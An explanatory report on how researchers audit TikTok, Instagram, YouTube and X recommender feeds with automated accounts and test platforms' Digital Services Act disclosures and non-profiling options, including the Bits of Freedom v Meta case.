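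More accounts help only if they are of the right kinds. In November 2024, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). A language model acted out 14 invented people, or personas, with 80 accounts each. For each persona, the researchers changed the apparent age of 20 accounts, the gender of 20 and the location of 20, and left the other 20 unchanged. Because the same persona controlled all 80 accounts, any systematic difference in their feeds should come from how X responded to age, gender or location.

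Averaged over all the personas, the changes made almost no detectable difference. Individual personas did show effects, but in different directions. About twice as many effects reached statistical significance as chance would produce, so perhaps half of the significant effects are flukes. An audit with a single persona might report a strong effect of age, and another might report no effect or the opposite one, even if neither team made a mistake.

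### Results that expire

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that when a bot lingered on sad videos, TikTok flooded its feed with depressing content in less than half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and, according to AlgorithmWatch, did not find this "rabbit hole". Either the effect had disappeared within five months, or it had depended on details that the second team did not reproduce. It is hard to tell afterwards which explanation is right.

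Changes to the platform's interface are the easiest to notice. TikTok altered the structure of its website several times during Mosnar and colleagues' study, and the structure also differed between countries. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* gives the example of a bot that looks for a cookie button labelled "Allow All" and gets stuck when the label becomes "Accept". The feed had also changed, with advertisements making up about one item in four and livestreams one in 20, far more than in the earlier studies. A bot needs a rule for handling each of these.

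Unlike a stuck bot, turnover in the videos on a platform can change an audit's result without any visible fault. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* describes four accounts that watched and liked videos from both sides of American politics in January 2026. They received mostly videos critical of the right, whereas several earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content. TikTok may have adjusted its system, or users may have been posting and watching more criticism of the government in office. The researchers suggest that current events may explain part of the result, and that identifying a lasting tendency would take months of data.

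Auditors could partly separate these explanations if earlier teams had published the lists of videos their bots received, but Mosnar and colleagues complain that the studies they reproduced had not done so. Rebuilding such a list later may not work because videos disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) recorded what an audit account saw on TikTok between July and November 2024, then looked for the same videos through TikTok's official research interface between March and June 2025, so its results also reflect videos that users or moderators had removed or hidden in the meantime.

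Some measurements are more stable over time than others. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) covers the second round of a study of misinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and its results were consistent with the first. But the study measured how common misinformation was on each platform, not how the feed responded to a particular user. An average over a large amount of content is likely to be more stable than the series of recommendations one account receives, so the consistent results are only weak evidence that personalisation results would also be stable.

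### From bots to people

Most TikTok audits have used the website because, as AlgorithmWatch reported, automating a browser is far easier than automating a phone app. About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, according to figures cited by Kaplan and colleagues, who know of no evidence on whether the recommender works the same way on the website and in the app. To study the app, they had to run it on simulated phones and get past the encryption on its traffic. The missing likes and follows show that the difference between the website and the app can matter.

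The platform may also recognise the bots. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more after it. Since the scenarios required about 42 accounts, it may have banned nearly half. In Italy it banned bots so quickly that the team had to give up. One probable cause was the proxy servers, which relay a bot's traffic so that it seems to come from another country, because some of them were not in the country the provider claimed.

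Before banning an account, a platform may restrict it without telling its owner, which users call shadow-banning. The account's feed then shows how the platform treats a suspected bot rather than an ordinary user. In the location experiment, the German account could not complete all its sessions because TikTok had flagged it as suspicious. Its feed was the only one from abroad that resembled the American feeds, and the researchers think this may be because it contained fewer videos.

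Even undetected bots behave differently from real users. In the 2026 audit of polarising topics, the 68 accounts watched to the end, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their interests. In one group, such videos soon made up about 70 percent of the feed, so the bots liked about that share of videos. The two real people recorded in *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) liked 6.5 percent of the 1,719 short videos they watched. Two people are too few to define normal behaviour, but even the donors with the most personalised feeds in Vombatkere and colleagues' study liked only 14 percent.

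A bot's starting history can matter just as much. In the same audit, some accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 political ones, and cooking then dominated their feeds. Others began with politics alone but also watched and liked any cooking video that came up later, and their feeds showed more political than cooking videos throughout. A real user's history is longer and messier than a bot's. Kaplan and colleagues, whose bots only watched, skipped or marked videos, state that they do not claim real users would see effects of the same size.

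### What the remedies cost

Mosnar and colleagues call for reproducible audits that run for long periods on several platforms and simulate users more realistically. Their study was part of AI-Auditology, a 23-month KInIT project that began in August 2024. The project also built tools for such audits and published its methods in June 2026. The results so far suggest that some remedies take little effort, while others only shift the effort elsewhere.

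Sharing code and data is one of the easier ways to make an audit repeatable. Mosnar and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing what earlier teams could easily have published, and they released their own code and data. But shared code goes out of date when the website changes. KInIT's *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026) proposes abstract scenarios to get around this. A scenario might specify 100 users of certain ages and interests, the keywords they search for and the kinds of video they like, without naming any particular video or button. Before each run, the auditors translate it into real accounts and instructions for one platform.

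Updating the keywords and videos for each run is meant to let auditors repeat the "same audit" on different platforms and at different times, with directly comparable results. This would have solved the problem of the outdated sports event. But because the content changes, it may still cause a difference between two runs. To attribute the difference to the recommender, auditors would need to record which videos were available or compare with control accounts from each period.

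KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) describes the software that runs these scenarios on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. The software takes a screenshot every second so that researchers can trace failures, and it monitors sessions for pop-ups and interface changes. Each running bot needs two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and a separate machine and a commercial language model help decide what it watches. The 68 accounts in the audit of polarising topics used TikTok for up to an hour a day over 9 or 15 days, nearly 1,000 hours in total. Computers can handle that, but people still have to help create the accounts, repair the bots when a platform changes and check the labels. The number of available proxy servers also limits how many bots can run.

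Researchers can address the problem that Mosnar and colleagues demonstrated by choosing several metrics before collecting data and reporting all of them. This takes almost no extra work, but it does require discipline. In KInIT's audit of advertising to minors, the researchers dropped politics, one of four topics, after collecting the data, because neither the model nor human checkers could label those videos reliably. That was sensible, but readers can trust such a decision more easily if researchers set the rule for excluding topics beforehand. KInIT suggests improving a model whose labels fall below a threshold such as 90 percent accuracy. In this audit, the labels for the type of advertisement matched one human checker in 90.3 percent of cases and the other in 88.5 percent, and the team accepted them.

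KInIT also argues that running many bots reduces the noise from wrong labels. This works for random errors, but if a model regularly labels satire as news, adding more bots won't correct the error.

More realistic bots are the most expensive remedy and the least certain to work. A language model can judge each video instead of looking for hashtags, but this takes time, and short-video platforms treat viewing time as a signal of interest. KInIT warns that spending more than a few seconds on a clip of 10 to 15 seconds may already count as interest. In Morosini and colleagues' study of X, the time an account spent on a post likewise depended on how fast the model worked. To give X enough activity to respond to, they also told the model to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, a quota that real users don't have.

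Zhao and colleagues went further and trained a model on the recorded behaviour of their two participants, whom an AI system had also interviewed about their habits. The model's predictions of viewing time were wrong by an average of 5.1 seconds for one participant, whose median viewing time was 5 seconds, and 19.1 seconds for the other, whose median was 7.3 seconds. An untrained language model did equally well on average error, but worse when errors were measured relative to the length of each view. Every additional simulated person needs new recordings and another interview, so this method involves much of the expense and intrusion that bots were supposed to avoid.

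Repeated audits depend on all of this working for months. Solarova and colleagues expect automation to make them possible without much manual labour, and point out that they could reveal whether a platform complies only temporarily. They also acknowledge that each platform needs its own bots, which auditors must adjust for each new question. KInIT's audit of polarising topics, published in March 2026, followed its accounts for at most 16 days, on one platform and from one country. The researchers left long-running audits of several platforms to future work.

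## Can an audit show that a platform describes its recommender truthfully?

Article 27 is about how a platform describes its recommender's main parameters, but even a reliable audit measures only the feed. To check whether the description is true, auditors need to find statements in it that an experiment could contradict, and some of what platforms write is too vague for that.

### What the platforms state

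TikTok sorts its parameters into user interactions, video information, and device and account settings. According to the help pages Fabbri quotes, user interactions include "content you like, share, comment on, and watch in full or ...".

YouTube lists eight "primary signals": watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, two kinds of negative feedback ("Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel") and satisfaction surveys. It says that the homepage "primarily relies on your watch history" and that the suggestion for the next video depends mainly on the current one. For Shorts, it doesn't say which signals matter most, only that the feed reflects "what we think you want to see next".

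Instagram goes into much more detail. Meta publishes "system cards" that each describe one recommender, and *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, last updated in November 2025, is one of them. According to the card, a lightweight model first narrows the candidates to about 100 reels. Other models then predict, for example, whether the user will leave a reel within three seconds, comment on it or follow its author. The card lists some of the signals used for each prediction, but not their weights. One prediction, that the user will reuse a reel's audio, appears twice with the same four signals in a different order, so the order presumably isn't a ranking.

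### Does the system use a listed signal?

Auditors can test a platform's description of its recommender with paired accounts, where a difference above the noise floor means that the signal being tested has some influence. Boeker and Urman's experiment supported TikTok's statement about follows. Kaplan and colleagues found support for its statement about "Not interested", although the effect often faded. TikTok says that it adjusts for things a user isn't interested in but doesn't say for how long, so the fading doesn't contradict its statement. Instagram promises in its card only that the system "will attempt to filter out similar content", and it is hard to think of a result that would contradict that.

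If the feeds don't differ, the result is harder to interpret. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) tried to give accounts a political leaning by having them passively watch many partisan videos, but the accounts' feeds didn't become noticeably political. The signal was probably too weak in that set-up. Another possible explanation, that TikTok ignores what people watch, would contradict both the platform's own description and the findings of Mosnar and colleagues. Accounts that searched for partisan channels and then watched their videos did get political feeds, but because they did both, the experiment can't show how much the searching contributed.

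Auditors can't prove that a signal has no influence, but they can show that its influence is smaller than some stated size. Suppose auditors test 40 pairs of accounts and find, allowing for error, that liking cooking videos raises their share of the feed by at most 2 percentage points, while watching them to the end raises it by at least 30. The platform may still be using likes, but it would struggle to defend calling them one of the most significant criteria for accounts of that kind.

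Auditors can't control some signals. Instagram's card, for example, includes how many times other users watched at least three seconds of a reel. A bot can't set that number, so an auditor can look for a correlation but can't easily run an experiment.

### Signals that are not on the list

An audit can refute a platform's claim that it does not use a signal by finding one clear effect of that signal, but it cannot prove the claim by failing to find one. Platforms usually qualify such claims, however. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as denying that a creator's follower count is a direct factor in recommendations. A creator with millions of followers may get more early views, and the system may respond to those views, so finding that TikTok favours large accounts would not refute the denial. An auditor would have to separate the effect of the follower count from the effects of everything that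 usually comes with it.

Claims to completeness are hard to test for a different reason. Meta said in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that the categories it was releasing covered the "vast majority of signals" used to rank posts from a person's network in Facebook's feed. Finding one unlisted signal would not refute the claim, and only Meta can count the total. A list of nearly all the signals could also still leave out the most influential one.

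Article 27 does not require a platform to list every signal its recommender uses, so an auditor who finds an unlisted signal also has to show that it matters enough to be a main parameter.

Comparing a company's own pages sometimes turns up a candidate for a missing main parameter. In its advice to creators, YouTube names a viewer's "interest affinity", meaning topics that the viewer has chosen or the system has inferred, and mentions factors beyond personalisation and performance. On another page, YouTube says that it considers "the reputation and the quality of a channel". None of these is among the eight primary signals it lists for viewers. Inferred interests may be little more than a summary of the watch history, but a channel's reputation doesn't come from the viewer's behaviour. If reputation has a large effect on what people see, the list for viewers lacks a main parameter, though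 the discrepancy alone doesn't show that the effect is large.

TikTok says that it uses "diversification labels" to categorise videos and vary the feed. In *Towards transparent recommender systems* (2025), Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues examined these labels using manually operated accounts before the German federal election of February 2025. They found content that they considered political but that TikTok had not classified as such. They also complained that TikTok's website doesn't explain how it classifies such content or how much weight each label has, and argued that Article 27 requires this information.

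They are probably right that users would want to know. Whether the article requires platforms to tell them depends on how much the labels change the feed, which their study could not measure. Because the labelling is inconsistent, auditors might be able to find out by taking similar party videos, some labelled political and some not, and comparing how often each kind appears soon after another political video. They would still need to ensure that the videos were equally popular and aimed at similar viewers.

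### Why a large effect need not mean a large weight

Statements about the relative importance of different factors are the hardest to check. According to WeRSM's *Here Is How TikTok's 'For You' Feed Algorithm Works*, TikTok once said that it gives device and account settings, which include language and country, less weight than other factors. Yet an account's country made a large difference to its feed by the stricter of Mosnar and colleagues' two hashtag measures. This result may not contradict TikTok's statement.

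Suppose a user likes every cooking video she finishes and skips all other videos. A recommender that favors likes gives a new video 3 points if she has liked similar ones and 1 more if she has finished similar ones. A recommender that favors watch time gives 1 point for the likes and 3 for the finished videos. Both give a new cooking video 4 points and a football clip none, so her feed is the same under either system. An auditor could not tell the two systems apart from her donated data, however much of it she provided, because she likes exactly the videos she finishes.

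A scripted account can break the correlation by finishing cooking videos without liking them, and by liking gardening videos but leaving them after two seconds. The like-heavy system then ranks gardening first, by 3 points to 1, while the watch-heavy system ranks cooking first.

If the account gets gardening videos, the auditors can conclude that likes matter a great deal to its feed, but not that likes have the larger weight in the ranking formula. A system could admit only videos on subjects the user has liked, then rank them purely by watch history. With enough gardening videos available, it would also fill the feed with gardening, even though likes have a weight of zero in its ranking formula.

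A real system may not have a single weight for auditors to find. According to Instagram's card, the time a user has spent watching reels feeds into several predictions, including whether they will share a reel outside Instagram and whether they will open one from the Explore page. The total influence of this viewing time depends on how the system combines those predictions, and probably differs from one reel to the next.

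Likewise, a user's country might have little weight in TikTok's ranking but still determine which videos are ranked at all. TikTok's statement could then be literally true, but readers would probably underestimate how much their country matters.

How serious this is legally depends on what "most significant in determining" the suggestions means. The phrase seems to refer to influence on what the user ends up seeing. If so, an audit measures roughly the right thing, at least for the kinds of account it tests, and the platform could not leave likes out of its description on the grounds that their weight in the formula is zero. To check a statement about the formula itself, a regulator has to ask the company. According to Fabbri, the Commission asked YouTube in October 2024 for information about the parameters its recommenders use.

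YouTube's statement about its homepage is easier to test, because users can remove the signal it concerns, their watch history. Anyone can confirm that with watch history turned off and no significant earlier history, the homepage shows no recommendations, only a search bar and a menu. This is weak evidence for the statement, because YouTube could have chosen to empty the page however much weight its recommender gives to watch history.

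A better test would start with several accounts that have the same watch history, subscriptions and likes, then delete one of these signals from each account and measure how much its homepage changes. Overlap between signals is a problem here too, because if people mostly like what they watch, deleting the likes may change very little when the watch history contains the same information. Auditors could also add each signal to an empty account, which would tend to give a larger estimate of its effect. If watch history had the largest effect in both tests, YouTube's statement would seem fairly well supported.

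### TikTok's reasons for individual videos

TikTok has also offered users reasons for individual recommendations. Social Media Today reported that when TikTok introduced them, it said it had "tried to make the technical details more easily understandable" by sorting the reasons into types, such as the user's interactions and the accounts they follow.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested whether these reasons were accurate. They used automated accounts to collect videos and TikTok's explanations, then compared the explanations with data about the videos and with what the accounts had done. Many explanations did not fit the accounts' behaviour. For example, an account that had never commented received the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of its recommended videos. This figure comes from one account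 and should not be taken as TikTok's overall error rate, although Solarova and colleagues restate it for accounts in general.

This evidence is unusually clear because the researchers controlled the account and know that it never commented. They can say the reason was false without measuring a noise floor or using a control account.

A false explanation is weaker evidence about the recommender itself. TikTok may generate the explanations with separate software that picks a plausible reason. Or the recommender may have chosen a video because people with similar habits had commented on such videos, and the explanation wrongly attributed those comments to the user. In either case TikTok misinformed the user, but its general statement that comments are a signal could still be true.

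An accurate reason would not prove much either. If TikTok says it showed an account a cooking video because the account had liked others, the account may indeed have liked them, but the system may have picked the video because it was popular. To test this, auditors could run a matching account that never likes anything and check whether it receives fewer of the videos that came with this reason. Mousavi and colleagues also found that explanations always included some generic reasons, such as that the video was popular in the user's country. Because such reasons come with every video, they can't explain why the system chose one over another.

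Article 27 does not mention reasons for individual videos, so a false reason is not automatically a breach, though it may matter more for risk management. According to Fabbri, the response to systemic risks that TikTok presented in its 2024 risk report included tools for understanding why it had recommended a video. The report also shows that TikTok still offered such explanations then. It is less clear whether today's app has them in the same form, or whether TikTok has corrected the errors.

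Solarova and colleagues also warn that an auditor who relies on the platform's explanations to judge compliance may be checking the system against its own mistakes.

### Does the description cover every recommender?

A platform can describe its main feed accurately and still omit its other recommenders. Comment sections are a good place to check for such omissions, because automated comment ranking counts as a recommender under the DSA even if every user sees the same order. Yan and Wu wanted to know whether the order of TikTok's comments also depends on the user.

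In April 2025 the researchers created 25 accounts on TikTok's website. Ten were meant to appear left-leaning and ten right-leaning, and five had no history. Each partisan account searched for five channels a day, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each, for at least three days. The researchers then checked whether TikTok's recommendations reflected the intended leaning. They kept 17 accounts for which more than 35 percent of the recommended videos were political and more of those political videos matched the intended side than the other. This check is a strength, because without it a lack of difference in the comments might only mean that the recommendations had not adapted to the accounts' leanings.

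These 17 accounts and the five without a history then opened the comments on 65 videos about the 2024 presidential election. The videos came from politically neutral outlets and had attracted comments from both sides. For each video, Yan and Wu measured how much every pair of accounts' top ten comments differed, and ranked the pairs by the size of the difference. They then calculated

R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

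where r_B is the average rank of pairs from different groups, r_W is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and N is the number of accounts compared. R is about 0 if left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differ no more from each other than accounts on the same side do. It is 1 if every mixed pair differs more than every matching pair. The matching pairs therefore serve as the noise floor.

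The accounts saw almost the same comments, but not always in the same order. R was close to zero for most videos, but above 0.25 for more than a quarter. In a group of 14 videos with strong effects, every result was significant at the 1 percent level. For any one comparison, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 65, so TikTok probably personalises the order on some videos. Yan and Wu also report that this group was significantly more personalised than the others, but that was nearly guaranteed because they used the R values to form the groups.

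They could examine whether the order of comments favoured a user's own side, but only for five videos, all from the broadcaster C-SPAN. On some of these, right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. The results for left-leaning comments went in both directions. This is too little evidence to support a general claim about political bias.

TikTok has disclosed this recommender. The comment recommender is one of the 11 TikTok recommenders in Fabbri's breakdown of disclosed signals, and Common Sense Media describes TikTok as recommending the comments it expects a user will most want to read. The experiment's results are consistent with that description. If TikTok had said that it ordered comments only by likes and dates, the results would have refuted it.

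Other disclosures have gaps. YouTube's page for viewers does not list comments among the places where YouTube makes recommendations, although Yan and Wu note that YouTube promotes "Top" comments. YouTube introduces the list with "places like", so it doesn't claim that the list is complete. Fabbri found that the documents he reviewed did not mention TikTok's STEM feed, which prioritises educational videos about science. He also reports that the relevant card left out Instagram's setting for the amount of political content, and that Facebook's card on notifications was blank until an update in March 2025.

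An auditor can find omissions like these without a sock-puppet account by going through the app, listing every place where software seems to choose or order items, and comparing the list with the platform's documents. This may be the most conclusive test of an Article 27 disclosure, because the platform can't attribute a missing description to noise.

### How much may a plain description leave out?

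Platforms have a reasonable case for simplifying their descriptions. Article 27 requires plain language, and Meta says explanations must make sense to "non-experts and experts alike". YouTube says its system learns from over 80 billion signals, which no document could list. Fabbri counts 442 disclosed signals for Instagram and 170 for TikTok, and even those are more than most users will read. Exact figures would also soon be out of date, since Instagram's models and signals "change frequently", according to its card.

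This is a convincing reason not to publish weights, which Article 27 doesn't require anyway, but it doesn't excuse false statements. If the real reason was that people with similar tastes had commented on similar videos, TikTok could have told the account so in a sentence almost as short as the one it gave.

The need for simplicity also doesn't explain why Instagram lists hundreds of signals without indicating which matter most. Fabbri argues that Instagram does not comply if "relative importance" means the relative weight of each parameter. Instagram's auditor, using its own definition of main parameters, concluded that Instagram did comply. YouTube's remark about watch history and the homepage shows that a platform can rank its signals in one sentence, and such a sentence may well inform users better than a long, unranked list.

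A single text is also unlikely to serve everybody. AlgorithmWatch argues that different groups need different explanations. A short summary for users could link to a fuller version for auditors, and Meta partly does this already. For Facebook's feed, it has published signals along with how often it tends to use them. But frequency doesn't show how important a signal is, since a system may consult it for every post and hardly ever change the order because of it.

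A description useful to auditors would specify whether each main signal makes a video more or less likely to be recommended, and whether the signal affects the initial selection of videos, their ranking or both. Platforms would also need to date each version of the description and keep the old ones, because an experiment from 2021 can't refute a description from 2025. Auditors could then compare their results with the description that applied on the day they ran their test accounts.

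## Can an audit show that users can turn profiling off?

Articles 27(3) and 38 give users of very large platforms the right to choose a feed that ignores their history. A platform can fail to honour that choice in two ways. It can make the option hard to find or keep switched on, which auditors can see by using the app. It can also offer an easy switch to a feed that is still shaped by the user's profile, which auditors need an experiment to detect.

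Bits of Freedom's lawsuit against Meta in the Netherlands concerned only the interface, but the group still took months to check whether Meta had obeyed the court.

### From complaint to court order

Bits of Freedom had already examined how several platforms present their feed options, and Mohanlal reported the results in *Investigation*. Facebook and Snapchat put the non-profiling feed on a separate page, and TikTok users had to tap and hold on a video to reach the setting. TikTok and Snapchat remembered the user's choice, but Facebook went back to the profiled feed whenever the user reopened the app.

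In April 2025 the group and other European organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Then the Dutch government fell, and the country called elections for 29 October. Rejo Zenger, the group's policy lead, told Jahangir (2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*) that the group could not wait for a European decision. The group asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent interim order.

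On 2 October 2025 the judge found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had breached the DSA. The ruling went through the apps screen by screen, and CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises the results:

| Screen | How users reached the non-profiling option | Easy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home (iPhone and web) | Direct switch from "For You" to "Following" | Yes |
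| Instagram home (Android) and Reels (all versions) | Behind the logo or a label, or only after a swipe | No |
| Facebook home | Through a menu on another screen | No |
| Facebook Reels | No such option | No |
| Comments on both apps | Direct switch to "Latest" | Yes |

On Facebook Reels, users could search for videos without profiling, but the judge did not accept a search page as a substitute for a feed. Article 38, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, requires a non-profiling option for "each of their recommender systems". Mohanlal had concluded that all the social media platforms in the study, including Facebook, formally met that article. An auditor who checks only whether an app has a non-profiling feed somewhere will miss a recommender system that lacks one.

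The judge also objected that both apps dropped the user's choice, so people who wanted to avoid profiling had to choose again each time. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains the judge's reasoning that someone who picks the chronological feed has probably thought about it, whereas someone who moves from the home screen to Reels has not decided to go back to profiling by doing so. The judge considered it plausible that having to choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue", and called the design a dark pattern, meaning an interface that distorts people's choices. Nobody had measured the fatigue, but in urgent proceedings the way the apps worked was sufficient evidence.

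Meta had two weeks to make the choice persistent and the option easy to reach on the screens that had failed. It would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The judge refused to order "Profiled" labels or extra explanations of the system. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), people who chose the alternative feed also lost direct access to their messages. The court did not rule on whether that is lawful, because the group had not asked for an order about it.

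### What Meta argued

Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election, when the matter would no longer be urgent. It also said that it could not make the changes in two weeks because they would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, finds these arguments inconsistent and reads them as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply at all. The inconsistency is weak evidence of this, because companies often make several arguments at once in a legal defence.

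Meta asked for an extension until 31 January 2026, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems, needed testing, and had to pass Apple's and Google's approval procedures. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave it until 31 December 2025, reasoning that a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the judge's ruling. So the judge's deadline was probably too short, though Meta had overestimated the time it needed at six to twelve months.

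Meta also argued that the question is for the Commission and other regulators at European level to decide. Fabbri considers this legally unsound, since people can also enforce the DSA through national courts. But Meta has a practical point, because the order applies only in the Netherlands and a judge elsewhere could read "directly and easily accessible" differently. According to Fabbri, the Commission has not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) that would settle what the phrase means.

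Meta withdrew its objections to the finding of a breach one working day before the appeal hearing, according to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), which Bits of Freedom wrote for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Meta told the court that it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties in its judgment of 10 March. It upheld the orders but did not re-examine whether Meta had broken the DSA, so the judgment adds less to the interpretation of Articles 27 and 38 than a second victory might suggest.

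The appeal judges raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it disobeyed, so it would reach the maximum after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. The case was still pending on 26 August 2026. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent across the EU, and that a ruling for Meta might let it bring back the old interface. But since Meta dropped its main objections on appeal, the Supreme Court may have little opportunity to interpret Articles 27 and 38.

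### Why one phone is not enough

Meta told the appeal court that about 4 percent of users would not see the changes until mid-March 2026, because it was still finding bugs. The judges noted that this was a small percentage but a significant number of people.

A tester can easily miss a small minority of accounts that still have the old interface. If 4 percent of accounts have it, a tester who checks 20 randomly chosen accounts has a 44 percent chance of seeing only the new one (0.96 to the power of 20). The tester would have to check 74 accounts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with the old interface.

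Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) describes how the group checked whether Meta had made the changes it was ordered to make. The group first worked out what those changes could look like, then tested the apps repeatedly over several months with help from users and technical experts. When a tester saw the wrong interface, the phone might not have received the update, Meta might have been running an A/B test, the app might have had a bug, or Meta might have applied the orders to only some users. The group concluded that Meta now seems to comply with all the orders, but the two are still discussing whether Meta met the deadline.

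A thorough interface test would list every recommender on every type of device. For each one, the auditors would record how many steps it takes to get from the screen where the items appear to the option to turn profiling off. They would then turn it off, visit other sections, close and reopen the app, and check whether it had stayed off. The Amsterdam orders cover those cases. Repeating the check after an app update, after logging out and on a new phone would also be sensible, though the orders do not mention these. The auditors should also note which functions disappear when the profiled feed is turned off. The country of each test account matters because the orders apply only in the Netherlands.

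A screen recording can prove that an app did not keep a user's choice, but whether an option is easy to find is more a matter of judgement. On appeal, Bits of Freedom complained about the small "v" next to "For You", which opens the list of feeds in Instagram's iPhone app. The court accepted Meta's explanation that this is a common symbol for a drop-down menu, and thought it plausible that users would understand it.

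The judges may have been right, but an experiment could have given them better evidence. Auditors could ask 100 people to find a feed that doesn't use their profile, and count how many manage it within a minute. The law does not set a pass mark, but 15 out of 100 would be hard to reconcile with "easily accessible", and 90 would support Meta's case. Figures on how many people use the option are less helpful, because a low number may mean either that users can't find it or that they don't want it.

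The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September. The guidelines state that platforms should present the profiled and non-profiled options equally and should not nudge users towards the profiled one. An auditor can therefore also compare the position, size and wording of the two choices. In its response to the draft, Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation. The guidelines are the Board's interpretation, not legislation, so a platform that falls short of them has not necessarily broken the law.

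### Does the feed still depend on the user's history?

How hard it is to test the feed itself depends on the kind the platform offers. If the feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, two accounts that follow the same 50 creators should get the same posts in the same order, apart from advertisements. Auditors can also check the order against posting times. The noise floor is close to zero, so any post that is missing or out of place needs an explanation.

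A feed of popular videos is harder, because the platform may pick partly at random from a large pool. In that case auditors can give accounts different histories and test whether the difference survives once profiling is off:

1. Create ten accounts with the same country, language, device type and stated age. None of them follows anybody.
2. Draw lots to decide which five will watch cooking videos and which five will watch football, and let them do so for a week with profiling on.
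3. Check that the two groups' profiled feeds now differ.
4. Switch profiling off on all ten accounts at the same moment. Record the next 200 videos that each receives, leaving every video after the same number of seconds.
5. Measure the distance between every pair of feeds, for example as 1 minus the Jaccard index.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as Yan and Wu's check that their partisan accounts received partisan videos.

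Ten accounts form 45 pairs, of which 25 are mixed (one cooking account and one football account) and 20 are matching (two accounts of the same kind). The auditors subtract the average distance between matching pairs from the average distance between mixed pairs. If the mixed pairs differ by 78 percent on average and the matching pairs by 70 percent, the gap is 8 percentage points.

Auditors can use a permutation test to find out whether chance could easily produce such a gap. If history has no influence on the feed, it makes no difference which accounts carry the label "cooking". So the auditors divide the same ten accounts into two groups of five in every possible way and calculate the gap each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a gap at least as large as the real one. If 2 of the 126 possible divisions do, the p-value is 2/126, or about 0.016. Researchers usually treat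 a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

This method assumes nothing about how the distances are distributed, but it needs enough accounts. With three accounts in each group, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the "cooking" label. These give only ten different divisions, because the distance between two feeds is the same in either direction and swapping the names of the groups does not change the gap. The real division always counts toward the p-value, which therefore cannot be lower than 1/10, even if the two groups' feeds have nothing in common.

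| Accounts in each group | Different divisions | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

Recording more videos from each account does not change these limits, because the test rearranges accounts, not videos. Auditors with only six accounts could instead predict a direction, for example that the cooking group will get more cooking videos. Swapping the groups then changes the result, so all 20 labellings count and the p-value can fall to 0.05. But they must make the prediction before they see the data.

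An audit of a whole platform needs even more accounts, because Article 38 applies to every recommender, and TikTok, for instance, has at least 11. If auditors test 11 independent feeds that are all free of profiling, each at the 5 percent level, they have a 43 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by 11, which lowers the threshold for each test to about 0.0045. Comparing five accounts with five others can't produce a p-value that low, but comparing six with six can.

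### What may lawfully remain in the feed

A significant difference shows that something about the accounts' histories affected the feed. It doesn't show profiling in the legal sense, because a system can use personal data without evaluating or predicting anything about the person.

Followed accounts are probably the clearest example of an input that a platform can lawfully use in one way but not in another. The Amsterdam orders mention a chronological feed as one kind of non-profiled option, which on Instagram means posts from accounts the user follows. A follow is an instruction to show an account's posts, and the platform can carry it out without guessing anything. But if the platform infers that a user who follows three chefs would like cookware, it is making a prediction about that user.

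Similarly, showing everyone in Belgium the videos that are popular there does not seem to involve evaluating anybody. But the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly covers analysing or predicting a person's location or movements, so a platform that worked out from someone's travels where they work or pray would be profiling them. Using a language the user has picked in the settings is easier to justify than using one the system has inferred from their viewing.

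Recommendations based on recent activity are the hardest to classify as profiling or not. A recommender might choose the next video only because it resembles the current one, then keep no record of either. The platform could say that it is comparing videos, not evaluating the viewer. Yet a viewer who lingers on sad videos would get more of them, which is much of what people hope to avoid by turning profiling off. The Amsterdam courts did not have to decide this question, because the case was about whether users could find the option and keep it selected.

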